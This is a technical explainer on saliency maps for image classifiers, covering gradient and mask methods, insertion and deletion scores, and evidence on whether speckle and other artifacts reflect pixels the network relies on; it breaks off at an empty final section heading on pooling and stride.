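# Whether visual artifacts in saliency maps mean anything to the network

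## What saliency maps are and what is called an artifact

A saliency map, also called a pixel-attribution map, is a picture used to explain an image classifier's answer. It gives every pixel in the original image a score that is meant to show how much that pixel mattered to the answer. People use these maps to check networks whose workings nobody can read directly, for instance to find out whether a classifier that answers "cow" responds to the cow or to the grass around it.

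Many of these maps contain marks that look to people as if they could not be evidence for anything. Such marks are usually called artifacts. The term describes only how a mark looks, so the network may or may not use the part of the image under it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a paper on making maps less noisy by averaging, suggested that pixels scattered seemingly at random may be central to the network's decision, or that the method of making the map may be a poor guide to importance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called the matter uncertain.

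### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 of them. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over the array and at each stop adds up the values underneath, each multiplied by its weight. Between such layers the network sets negative results to zero, and at some points it shrinks the array. It can do this by keeping only the largest value in each small block (max-pooling) or by sliding the grid two positions at a time (a stride of 2). The last layer yields one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

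$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its answers match the labels of example images as often as possible. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studied a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

### Maps from derivatives

Simonyan and colleagues used that network to introduce the gradient map, which differentiates the class score with respect to each pixel:

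$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ changes and all other pixels stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes every derivative, so the method is fast. Where a pixel has three colour values, the map keeps the largest of the three derivative magnitudes.

Simonyan and colleagues justified saliency maps by comparison with a linear model, where they argued that the size of a weight clearly defines the importance of its pixel. Near any given image, the linear function $w \cdot x + b$ approximates the network's class score fairly well, with the derivatives of the score as the weights $w$.

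*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses the same linear model to reach the opposite conclusion. The derivative of $w \cdot x + b$ with respect to $x$ is $w$, whatever the image. Suppose a four-pixel image is $x=(1,\,1,\,0,\,2)$, with mid-gray as 0, and the model has weights $w=(2,\,1,\,3,\,-0.5)$ and constant $b=0$. The score is $2+1+0-1=2$, and the gradient map is $|w|=(2,\,1,\,3,\,0.5)$. The map is highest at the third pixel, which added nothing to the score. The gradient therefore measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed. A pixel's contribution is the amount it added to the score, which in a linear model is $w_i x_i$, here $(2,\,1,\,0,\,-1)$.

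The corresponding map for a network is gradient times input:

$$A_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Fong and Vedaldi derived gradient × input by multiplying each pixel by a factor $m_i$, set to 1, and asking how the score changes as $m_i$ starts to decrease. But Smilkov and colleagues noted that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, also points out that the contributions add up to the score only when the function is linear.

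Real networks are not linear, so their gradients vary from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi held that this reduces the problem without removing it. Nonlinearity also creates a new problem because a derivative is local. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$ from two pixels has an output and derivatives of 0 whenever the pixel values sum to more than 1. A gradient map would then leave both pixels dark, even though setting both to 0 would raise the output to 1.

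### Maps from masks, and the question of infill

The other main approach edits the image and watches the answer. A mask $m$ assigns each pixel a number between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep), and something has to go where the removed pixels were. That replacement is the infill, $r$:

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Fong and Vedaldi search for the smallest removal that destroys the answer, by minimising

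$$\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+P_c(\tilde{x})$$

where the first term is the price of removing pixels and the second is the probability the network still gives to the class. Their "preservation game" reverses the aim and looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the probability high. The search starts from some mask and improves it step by step, 300 times in their standard setting, with a total-variation penalty to keep the mask smooth. A result of this kind is open to a direct check. Another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck; when Fong and Vedaldi covered the bumper, the probability of "truck" went up, from 0.717 to 0.850.

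*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaces the search with random masking. It runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average probability over the copies that kept it. This needs no access to the network's internals, but it requires running the network very many times.

Every mask method has to replace the pixels it hides, and no replacement is neutral. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues searched for masks using pixels from another, randomly chosen image as the fill. The edit can add evidence of its own. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a classifier may label an oval patch of image on a plain canvas "balloon".

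The four-pixel example shows how much the effect of removing a pixel depends on the infill, even when the classifier is fully known. With gray (0) as infill, removing pixel 1 lowers the score by 2 and removing pixel 3 doesn't change it. With a lighter infill of 1, removing pixel 1 doesn't change the score, because the pixel already has that value, and removing pixel 3 raises the score from 2 to 5. In a linear model, a pixel's contribution is $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the infill value. Gradient times input is the special case where $r_i = 0$.

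### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed the two scores that most later papers use to compare maps. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, adds the original pixels from most to least important according to the map, and records the class probability after each addition. Deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting probability curve, a number between 0 and 1. A good map should have a high insertion score, since adding the important pixels raises the probability early, and a low deletion score, since removing them lowers it early.

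For the four-pixel image, suppose there is one rival class whose score is always 0, so the probability is $e^S/(e^S+1)$. Gradient times input ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, from the largest contribution to the most negative. The infill is gray.

| Step | Pixels present (insertion) | Score | Probability | Pixels present (deletion) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.500 |
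| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.953 | 3, 4 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 4 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.881 | none | 0 | 0.500 |

With so few pixels, the area is the average of the four probabilities, as Gupta and colleagues define it. Gradient times input scores 0.917 for insertion and 0.384 for deletion. The gradient map ranks the pixels 3, 1, 2, 4 and does worse on both, with 0.804 and 0.537, because the pixel it ranks first is already gray. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, which here gives about 0.53 for gradient times input and 0.27 for the gradient map.

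These scores deserve some caution. Deletion starts with images close to the original, while insertion starts with images far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that insertion therefore favors spread-out maps, while deletion favors sharp ones. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) found that the two scores contradicted each other in its experiments, and objected that replacing pixels creates sharp contrasts for the network that were absent from its training data. Gupta and colleagues are less concerned about this, saying that image networks still work on masked inputs in practice.

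Conventions also differ. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred canvas to avoid sharp edges, but replace deleted pixels with gray because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Nielsen and colleagues stop after 45 per cent of the pixels, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop at 3.6 per cent. Comparing scores across papers makes little sense without checking these details.

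### What people call an artifact

The most familiar kind of artifact is scattered speckle. Smilkov and colleagues show the gradient map of a photograph of a gazelle. The bright dots gather roughly where the animal stands, but many lie elsewhere, and each bright pixel may have a dark neighbor that looks the same in the photograph.

Checkerboard grids are a more regular artifact. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example, in which a two-by-two grid of weights, three of them +1 and one −1, slides with a stride of 2 over a 16-by-16 image whose pixels all equal 1. Each pixel meets exactly one weight, so the derivative of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and +1 at the other three. The gradient is therefore patterned even though the image is uniform. Muzellec and colleagues found grids in the gradients of a much larger network,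 just behind its max-pooling layers.

Herdt and colleagues treat the grid as noise and try to remove it, which is reasonable for someone who wants to recognise cell nuclei in the map. The derivatives in their example are still correct, though, and in some layers the grid has a simple meaning. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes 1×1 convolutions with a stride of 2 in two standard networks, ResNet34 and ResNet50. Such a convolution uses only one quarter of its input positions, and only those positions receive any gradient from it.

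Mask searches produce different shapes, ragged or swirling. Fong and Vedaldi searched for a mask that would stop a network recognising a cup, and got one with intricate swirls along the rim. In another picture, the mask should have deleted a pole, but the search put sharp marks in the sky instead. Both edits stopped the network from giving the right answer. Fong and Vedaldi use "artifact" mainly for this odd behaviour of the network on unnatural inputs, which is easy to confuse with what most other authors mean by the word, the odd look of the map.

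Finally, highlights on background that seems irrelevant to a person are also called artifacts. Fong and Vedaldi show gradient maps with strong responses well outside the object. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, highlights only the book. Molnar calls this senseless but concedes that nobody has the true explanation to compare it with.

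### Three senses of "meaningful to the network"

Much of the disagreement about such marks arises because a bright pixel can be "meaningful" in more than one sense. One sense is sensitivity, which is whether changing the pixel would change the output. The gradient measures this, at least for very small changes. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel is the most meaningful in this sense.

Or the question may be whether the network relied on the pixel for this image as it stands. If gray is the baseline, the first pixel then matters most and the third does not matter at all. *ConwayNet* (2026) describes a full-scale network in which sensitivity and reliance differ. Its units damp their neighbours, and its gradient maps favour the object over the background. Yet accuracy fell to 79.8 per cent with noise on the background, compared with 85.3 per cent with noise on the same number of object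 pixels. The paper concludes that the maps reflect a sensitivity built into the damping mechanism, not what the network relies on. Reliance is also the hardest of the three properties to test, because every test has to alter the image and so measures the network's response to the altered version.

A pattern can also be meaningful because it predicts the label across the data. For example, grass predicts cows in many photo collections, though a given network may not use the grass. Finding out whether a pixel is predictive requires a set of labelled images and can't be done by inspecting $w$ and $x$ alone. Even a map that looks excellent can mislead about this. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that many methods may highlight an object because it stands out from its surroundings, whether or not it carries information about the label, and calls for new tests in which the informative features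 blend into the background.

A network's output may be sensitive to a speckled pixel even if the network doesn't rely on that pixel, so two researchers who disagree about whether the pixel is meaningful could both be right.

### Ways of judging a map

Gupta and colleagues divide tests of saliency maps into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic evaluation uses only the data and the network that the map explains. Examples are insertion, deletion, and the measures of completeness and soundness that Gupta and colleagues propose. An extrinsic evaluation adds something else, such as human ratings, outlines of objects or a newly trained network. The pointing game, a typical case, counts how often the highest point of the map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Simonyan and colleagues also tested their maps by locating objects, and their five guesses included the correct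 labelled box for 53.6 per cent of the test images. This is a respectable result for a network trained without any boxes, but it is evidence about the location of objects.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They wrote about language, but Nielsen and colleagues apply the same terms to image maps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues had earlier made much the same point with a photograph of a car on a road. If the network classifies the photograph as "car" because of the road, a correct map highlights the road, so it scores worse on a test based on the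 car's outline.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. Retraining a network on images that lack the highlighted pixels is an extrinsic test meant to measure faithfulness, though Nielsen and colleagues object that it examines a different network from the one the map explains. Insertion and deletion tests are intrinsic and have the same aim, but the values used to replace missing pixels can distort their results. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would be strictly faithful and proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead. Researchers have not settled how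 to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

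## The view that strange-looking pixels are evidence the network uses

Some researchers think a faithful saliency map should sometimes look wrong to people. They argue that a network in training can learn any pattern that helps it match the labels, including patterns people can't see. If the network comes to depend on such patterns, a correct map will highlight places where people see nothing of interest. On this view, a map that always highlights what a person would look at, such as a dog's face, may deserve more suspicion than one covered in specks.

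Smilkov and colleagues raised this view only as a possibility, and Gupta and colleagues also note that apparent artifacts may matter to the network. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on what networks can learn and which pixels they need. It is strong evidence that networks use patterns invisible to people, but much weaker evidence that any particular speck on a saliency map marks such a pattern.

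### Patterns that predict the label but that nobody sees

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these mistakes, which researchers had tended to treat as aberrations, can come from patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features.

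Their definition covers two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, for example all changes below a certain size:

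$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on untouched images and stops doing so once somebody may make the worst permitted change.

A pattern can be both reliable and invisible, as an invented example shows. Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Every pixel is 0.001 brighter than average in cat photographs and 0.001 darker in dog photographs, and each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. A single pixel barely helps tell cats from dogs, but the average of all 10,000 varies at random by only 0.0001, so a shift of 0.001 is ten standard deviations and separates the two almost without error. A classifier that uses this average would label a cat photograph as a dog if every pixel were darkened by 0.002, which is about half of one of the 256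 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

If the size of the shift varies from pixel to pixel with no visible pattern, the best linear classifier weights each pixel in proportion to its shift, and its gradient map, $|w|$, looks like random speckle. The speckle would show exactly how strongly the classifier weights each pixel.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain such patterns. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class, made a small change that caused an ordinary trained network to assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the first network, the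 new one should have learned nothing about real cats. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection used to train many standard classifiers.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal test images, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
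| Altered images, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The lowest row, which uses the fixed rule, is more convincing than the one with random targets, although its numbers are smaller. With random targets, the alteration may add a little visible information about the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy this way. Under the fixed rule, every dog image might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from what a dog visibly looks like would classify real dogs as cats. The network still chose the right class 43.7 per cent of the time, even though the visible features counted against it.

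Ilyas and colleagues argued from this that methods which build human expectations into an explanation, such as a saliency map, hide predictive features that ordinary networks use. As long as networks rely on such features, they wrote, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so anyone who wants both has to change the training. They also analysed a simple model with two classes drawn from bell-shaped distributions, where adversarial training brought the direction of the classifier's gradient closer to the line joining the two class averages. They suggested this is one reason the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more sensible to people. If so, at least some of the untidiness in a saliency map comes from the network.

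However, the accuracy figures are not evidence about saliency maps, because the alterations may spread over the whole image and a feature in this sense need not have a location. Ilyas and colleagues also mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, and that a new network can't learn to classify normal images from them. So only some of the tiny patterns that change a network's answer predict the label, and a person could not tell which ones by looking at the pixels.

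Whether even the predictive patterns are real is disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares them across several ways of training a network and denies, in its title, that they are real. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, asks whether they belong to the objective world. It also reports that for two methods of making adversarial images, people's labels agreed with the machine's well above chance, so the patterns people use and the patterns networks use may be less distinct than the argument assumes.

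### X-rays with no visible anatomy

In one case from medical imaging, even experts can't see the pattern. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random patient from a given racial group above a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including collections from other hospitals. Simpler explanations fell far short, with body-mass index alone giving 0.55 and the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61.

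Gichoya and colleagues then filtered the images. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and shading and keeps only fine detail. Networks trained on X-rays filtered this way still performed well when the images had no recognisable structure and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays. Performance also stayed high with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and blurs the image, until the blurring became severe. The useful information was evidently present at every level of detail.

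This clearly shows that a network can use information people cannot see, but it does little to support the idea that saliency maps reveal that information. Gichoya and colleagues made saliency maps for these networks and called them "non-contributory", because no region consistently informed the decisions. When they covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. In most cases, a network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. If nearly every part of the image carries the signal, people can't learn much about what the signal is from a ranking of pixels.

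Later studies disagree about where the signal comes from. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* could not reproduce similarly accurate predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart, and suggests that networks infer race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. If networks infer race indirectly, the X-ray pattern would represent something other than race itself, but radiologists would still be unable to see it.

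### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) came closer to the question of saliency maps in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by asking which individual pixels a network needs. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a chosen threshold when all other pixels are set to the average value.

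They found these sets by backward selection:

1. Start with the whole image and try hiding each pixel in turn.
2. Permanently hide the one whose loss reduces the network's confidence least.
3. Repeat with the pixels that remain until none are left, and keep a record of the order.
4. Bring the pixels back in reverse order, so that the last to go returns first, and stop when the confidence reaches the threshold.

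This is practical for a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 1,024 pixels. A 299-by-299 ImageNet image would need about 4 billion runs of the network, so for those images Carter and colleagues used the gradient to choose which pixels to hide, and hid 100 at a time.

On CIFAR-10, less than 5 per cent of the pixels was enough, on average, for 99 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3, a standard network, needed 9.1 per cent of the image for 90 per cent confidence. The selected pixels look like coloured dust to a person. In the ImageNet examples, many of them also lie outside the object, such as on the plate and table in a photograph of a pizza, on bamboo in one of a panda, and in the sky around a traffic light.

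Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5 per cent of each CIFAR-10 image and showed 100 such images to four people. They named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. With 30 per cent of the pixels they reached 40.0 per cent, and with half of them 68.2 per cent. It was a small panel, but the gap to the networks is enormous:

| Network | Full images | Same network, 5% it selected | New network, trained and tested on selected 5% | New network, trained and tested on random 5% |
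|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

New networks trained on only the dots classified the dots in test images almost perfectly, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the dots are valid statistical signals in the data. The original network's confidence in the dots would not have been enough to show this, because a network can be confident about nonsense. They argued that if a network relies only on such pixels, a faithful method should output them even though they look nonsensical, and that a method that favours human expectations may mislead its users.

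That conclusion about methods follows if the network does rely on the dots. The retraining result is weaker support for this than it looks, because the new network's accuracy closely matches that of the network that chose the pixels. A ResNet20 scores 92.5 per cent on full images. When Carter and colleagues trained one on pixels selected by a ResNet18, it scored 94.9 per cent, almost the same as the ResNet18 itself. A ResNet18 trained on a ResNet20's selection scored 92.5 per cent, down from 95.2 on full images. Carter and colleagues took these results as a sign that the subsets hold valid signal for any architecture. A simpler reading is that each selection encodes the first network's prediction, including its mistakes, and the new network learns to recover that prediction. Some of this could be label leakage, where the positions of the kept pixels reveal the class whatever their colours.

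Other results from the same experiments are also reasons for caution. Networks trained on full images did poorly on each other's selected pixels. One ResNet18 classified its pixels with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but another ResNet18 reached only 25.8 per cent on the same pixels, and other architectures reached 27.5 and 29.2 per cent. On ImageNet, selection seems to matter little. An Inception v3 trained on the selected 10 per cent of the pixels reached 71.4 per cent, and one trained on a random 10 per cent reached 64.5 per cent. Much of the signal is available almost anywhere in a photograph to a network trained on sparse images.

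The ResNet20's pixel subsets gathered in a band along the bottom edge of the image, which was an artifact of the search. Carter and colleagues suspected that the program was breaking ties between equally unimportant pixels in a fixed order. When they broke the ties at random instead, the pixels moved towards the centre. The band had still been sufficient for the network, so an odd-looking mark can be sufficient even when the software determines its position.

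This makes the ImageNet result harder to interpret. The pixels again gathered near the borders, and Carter and colleagues inferred that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But they found those subsets with the gradient version of the search, which also produced edge-heavy subsets on CIFAR-10. They replied that every subset is valid because the network makes the same prediction from it alone. This shows that border pixels are sufficient, but not that the network depends on them when the whole photograph is present.

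### Minimal pixel sets since 2025

Newer networks can also classify from a small part of an image. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. Their search divides the image into blocks, covers combinations of blocks, and subdivides the ones that preserve the network's answer. After repeating this from 20 random starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and restores them in order until the original answer returns. The large networks EVA Giant and ConvNeXt-V2 Huge needed about 5 per cent of the image on average, while the older Inception networks needed 23 to 25 per cent.

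Different networks used different pixels. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best networks of the five families. For one photograph of a seashell, a ResNet152 needed only a small patch, in a completely different part of the image from the pixels the other networks needed. In another case, two networks had nearly the same pixel set but gave different answers, "television" and "home theater", so knowing where the sufficient pixels are is evidently not enough to know how a network uses them.

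Some of Carter and colleagues' findings did not hold in Kelly and colleagues' later work. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets of pixels for wrong answers than for right ones, and suggested that relying on sparse, meaningless pixels leads to mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet, where the sets for wrong answers were larger by about 2.6 per cent of the image. Inception v3 needed 9.1 per cent of the image in the earlier work and 23.9 per cent in the later, even though Kelly and colleagues accepted sets that left the network with low confidence, which should have made the sets smaller. The images and trained weights differed, but the search method is also a likely cause. The later search worked down from blocks, which favours connected patches, while the earlier one hid pixels one group at a time, which allows scattered pixels to remain.

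The change in search method may affect how strange the result looks. Kelly and colleagues note that in earlier tests their tool's pixel sets almost always fell inside, or at least overlapped, the outline a person had drawn around the object. They don't claim that a set contains the only information the network used. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a search for small groups of regions that keep 90 per cent of the original score. It likewise notes that one image often has several such groups.

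Pixels can suffice for a network's answer without being necessary for it, so their sufficiency alone doesn't establish that the network uses them. Suppose a network answers "panda" whenever it detects either bamboo or a black-and-white face. In a photograph with both, it would still answer "panda" if either one were masked. Recent definitions allow for this. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines a sufficient set only by what happens when all other pixels are masked, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes such a set from one that is also necessary. *MiSS* (2026), which applies the idea to three-dimensional point clouds, limits its guarantee, including any claim of necessity, to the chosen threshold and method of removing points.

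### A highlighted corner that did matter

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) contains the best example of a strange highlight that proved correct. Clever Hans was a horse that people around 1900 believed could count, and Lapuschkin and colleagues use his name for classifiers that get the right answer from an accidental cue.

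Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on the same 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was an older type of system built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's whole output among the pixels. For one horse photograph, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other system's map was brightest in the lower left corner.

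That corner, which a person might well have dismissed as an artifact of the map, contained a small line of text naming the source of the photograph. About one fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), nobody involved had noticed for many years.

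By editing the images, Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the older system used the tag. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened that system's "horse" answer but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older system's answer from "car" to "horse". The edits therefore supported both the older system's odd-looking map and the network's sensible one.

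The neural network had also learned to use a hidden cue, the padding around photographs of aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the team had filled in the borders of the others. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only when a program grouped similar maps together. A highlight on an empty border is easy to overlook when one expects the evidence to be on the aeroplane.

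*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, lists many more such cues, including hospital identifiers and scanner properties in medical images. Unlike speckle, a source tag is a visible object in a definite place. Once the map had drawn attention to it, people could see what it was, think of a reason it might predict "horse", and move it to another picture.

### From invisible patterns to a particular speck

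The evidence refutes the common argument that a saliency map must be wrong because its highlights make no sense to a person, but it doesn't show that the highlights are right. Specks are evidence of a hidden pattern only to the extent that they would be rarer without one.

Speckle may be only weak evidence that a network relies on the pixels where it appears. Suppose, hypothetically, that speckle appears in 95 per cent of gradient maps when the network relies on scattered pixels and in 90 per cent when it doesn't. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should, on seeing speckle, raise the probability of reliance from 50 to only about 51 per cent. The real rates may be further apart, but Smilkov and colleagues gave a reason to expect speckle in both cases. They suggested that a network's derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same, which would produce specks whether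 or not the network relies on the pixels under them.

Testing the strange-looking pixels directly would settle whether the network uses them in a given case. One could alter only the pixels that the map shows as bright and check whether the network's output changes more than it does after the same alteration to an equal number of nearby pixels that the map shows as dark. The result would depend on the replacement values, so it would be sensible to try several. Another option is to train a network on images with a planted cue, so that the experimenter knows in advance what a correct map should highlight.

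## The view that the noise comes from gradients and architecture

Other researchers think speckle and grids come from the way a gradient map is made. They argue that differentiating a network with many layers produces these marks whether or not anything in the photograph corresponds to them. This view is compatible with the evidence that networks use patterns people can't see. It implies only that specks on a gradient map aren't a good guide to where those patterns are.

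Researchers have proposed several causes of the noise, and more than one may contribute to the same map. The network's derivatives may change sharply between images that look identical. Pooling and strided layers may send the derivative to one position and skip its neighbours. The network may also pass irrelevant parts of the image through to its output. Some of what a map shows may depend on the network's random initialization.

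### Derivatives that fluctuate between identical-looking images

Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network makes its decision, but they thought it more likely that the raw derivative is a poor measure of importance. Many networks set negative values to zero between layers, so the class score is made of linear pieces joined at corners, and its derivative can jump when a small change to the image moves it from one piece to the next. Typical training also does nothing to make the derivative vary smoothly.

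They illustrated this with a plot. Starting from a photograph $x$, they gradually added a faint random pattern $\epsilon$ with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. For a single pixel, they plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to its red, green and blue values, each as a fraction of the largest derivative in the whole image. These fractions vary widely, enough to change how bright the pixel would look on a saliency map. But the plot covers only one pixel in one photograph, so it can't show how common such variation is.

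A function of one variable shows how a nearly straight line can have wildly varying derivatives:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x)$$

The sine term never moves $f$ by more than 0.01, so a graph of $f$ from 0 to 1 looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But the derivative covers the whole range from −9 to 11 every time $x$ grows by about 0.006. Suppose a class score adds up $f$ over all the pixels of a plain gray wall. The pixels matter equally, but their values differ slightly in the third decimal place, so the gradient map is covered in speckle.

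SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the derivatives over $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The derivatives keep their signs until after the averaging, so that positive and negative swings can cancel. In the one-variable example, an average over an unlimited number of copies would recover the slope of 1 once the noise was strong enough:

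| Noise level $\sigma$ | Range of the averaged derivative |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |

With only 50 copies, even the strongest noise in the table would leave a typical error of about 1, as large as the slope. On real photographs, Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies and got the best-looking maps with noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used 50 copies and 10 per cent noise in 2025 to clean up some of its maps.

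SmoothGrad averages over images that look different, which doesn't quite match the argument for it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 10 per cent is ten times as strong as the faint pattern in the plot, and a person can easily see it. A cleaner map therefore doesn't prove that fluctuations between indistinguishable images caused the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture and judged the maps by eye. They noticed that smoothing helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, and they allowed that it might work for some other reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

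SmoothGrad may also add noise of its own. A black pixel is at the bottom of the valid range, so random noise pushes it below black in half the copies, and the network then processes an impossible image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures how likely a noisy value is to fall outside the valid range, and reports a probability as high as 12.62 per cent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of SmoothGrad that keeps every copy within the range.

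### How pooling and stride produce grids

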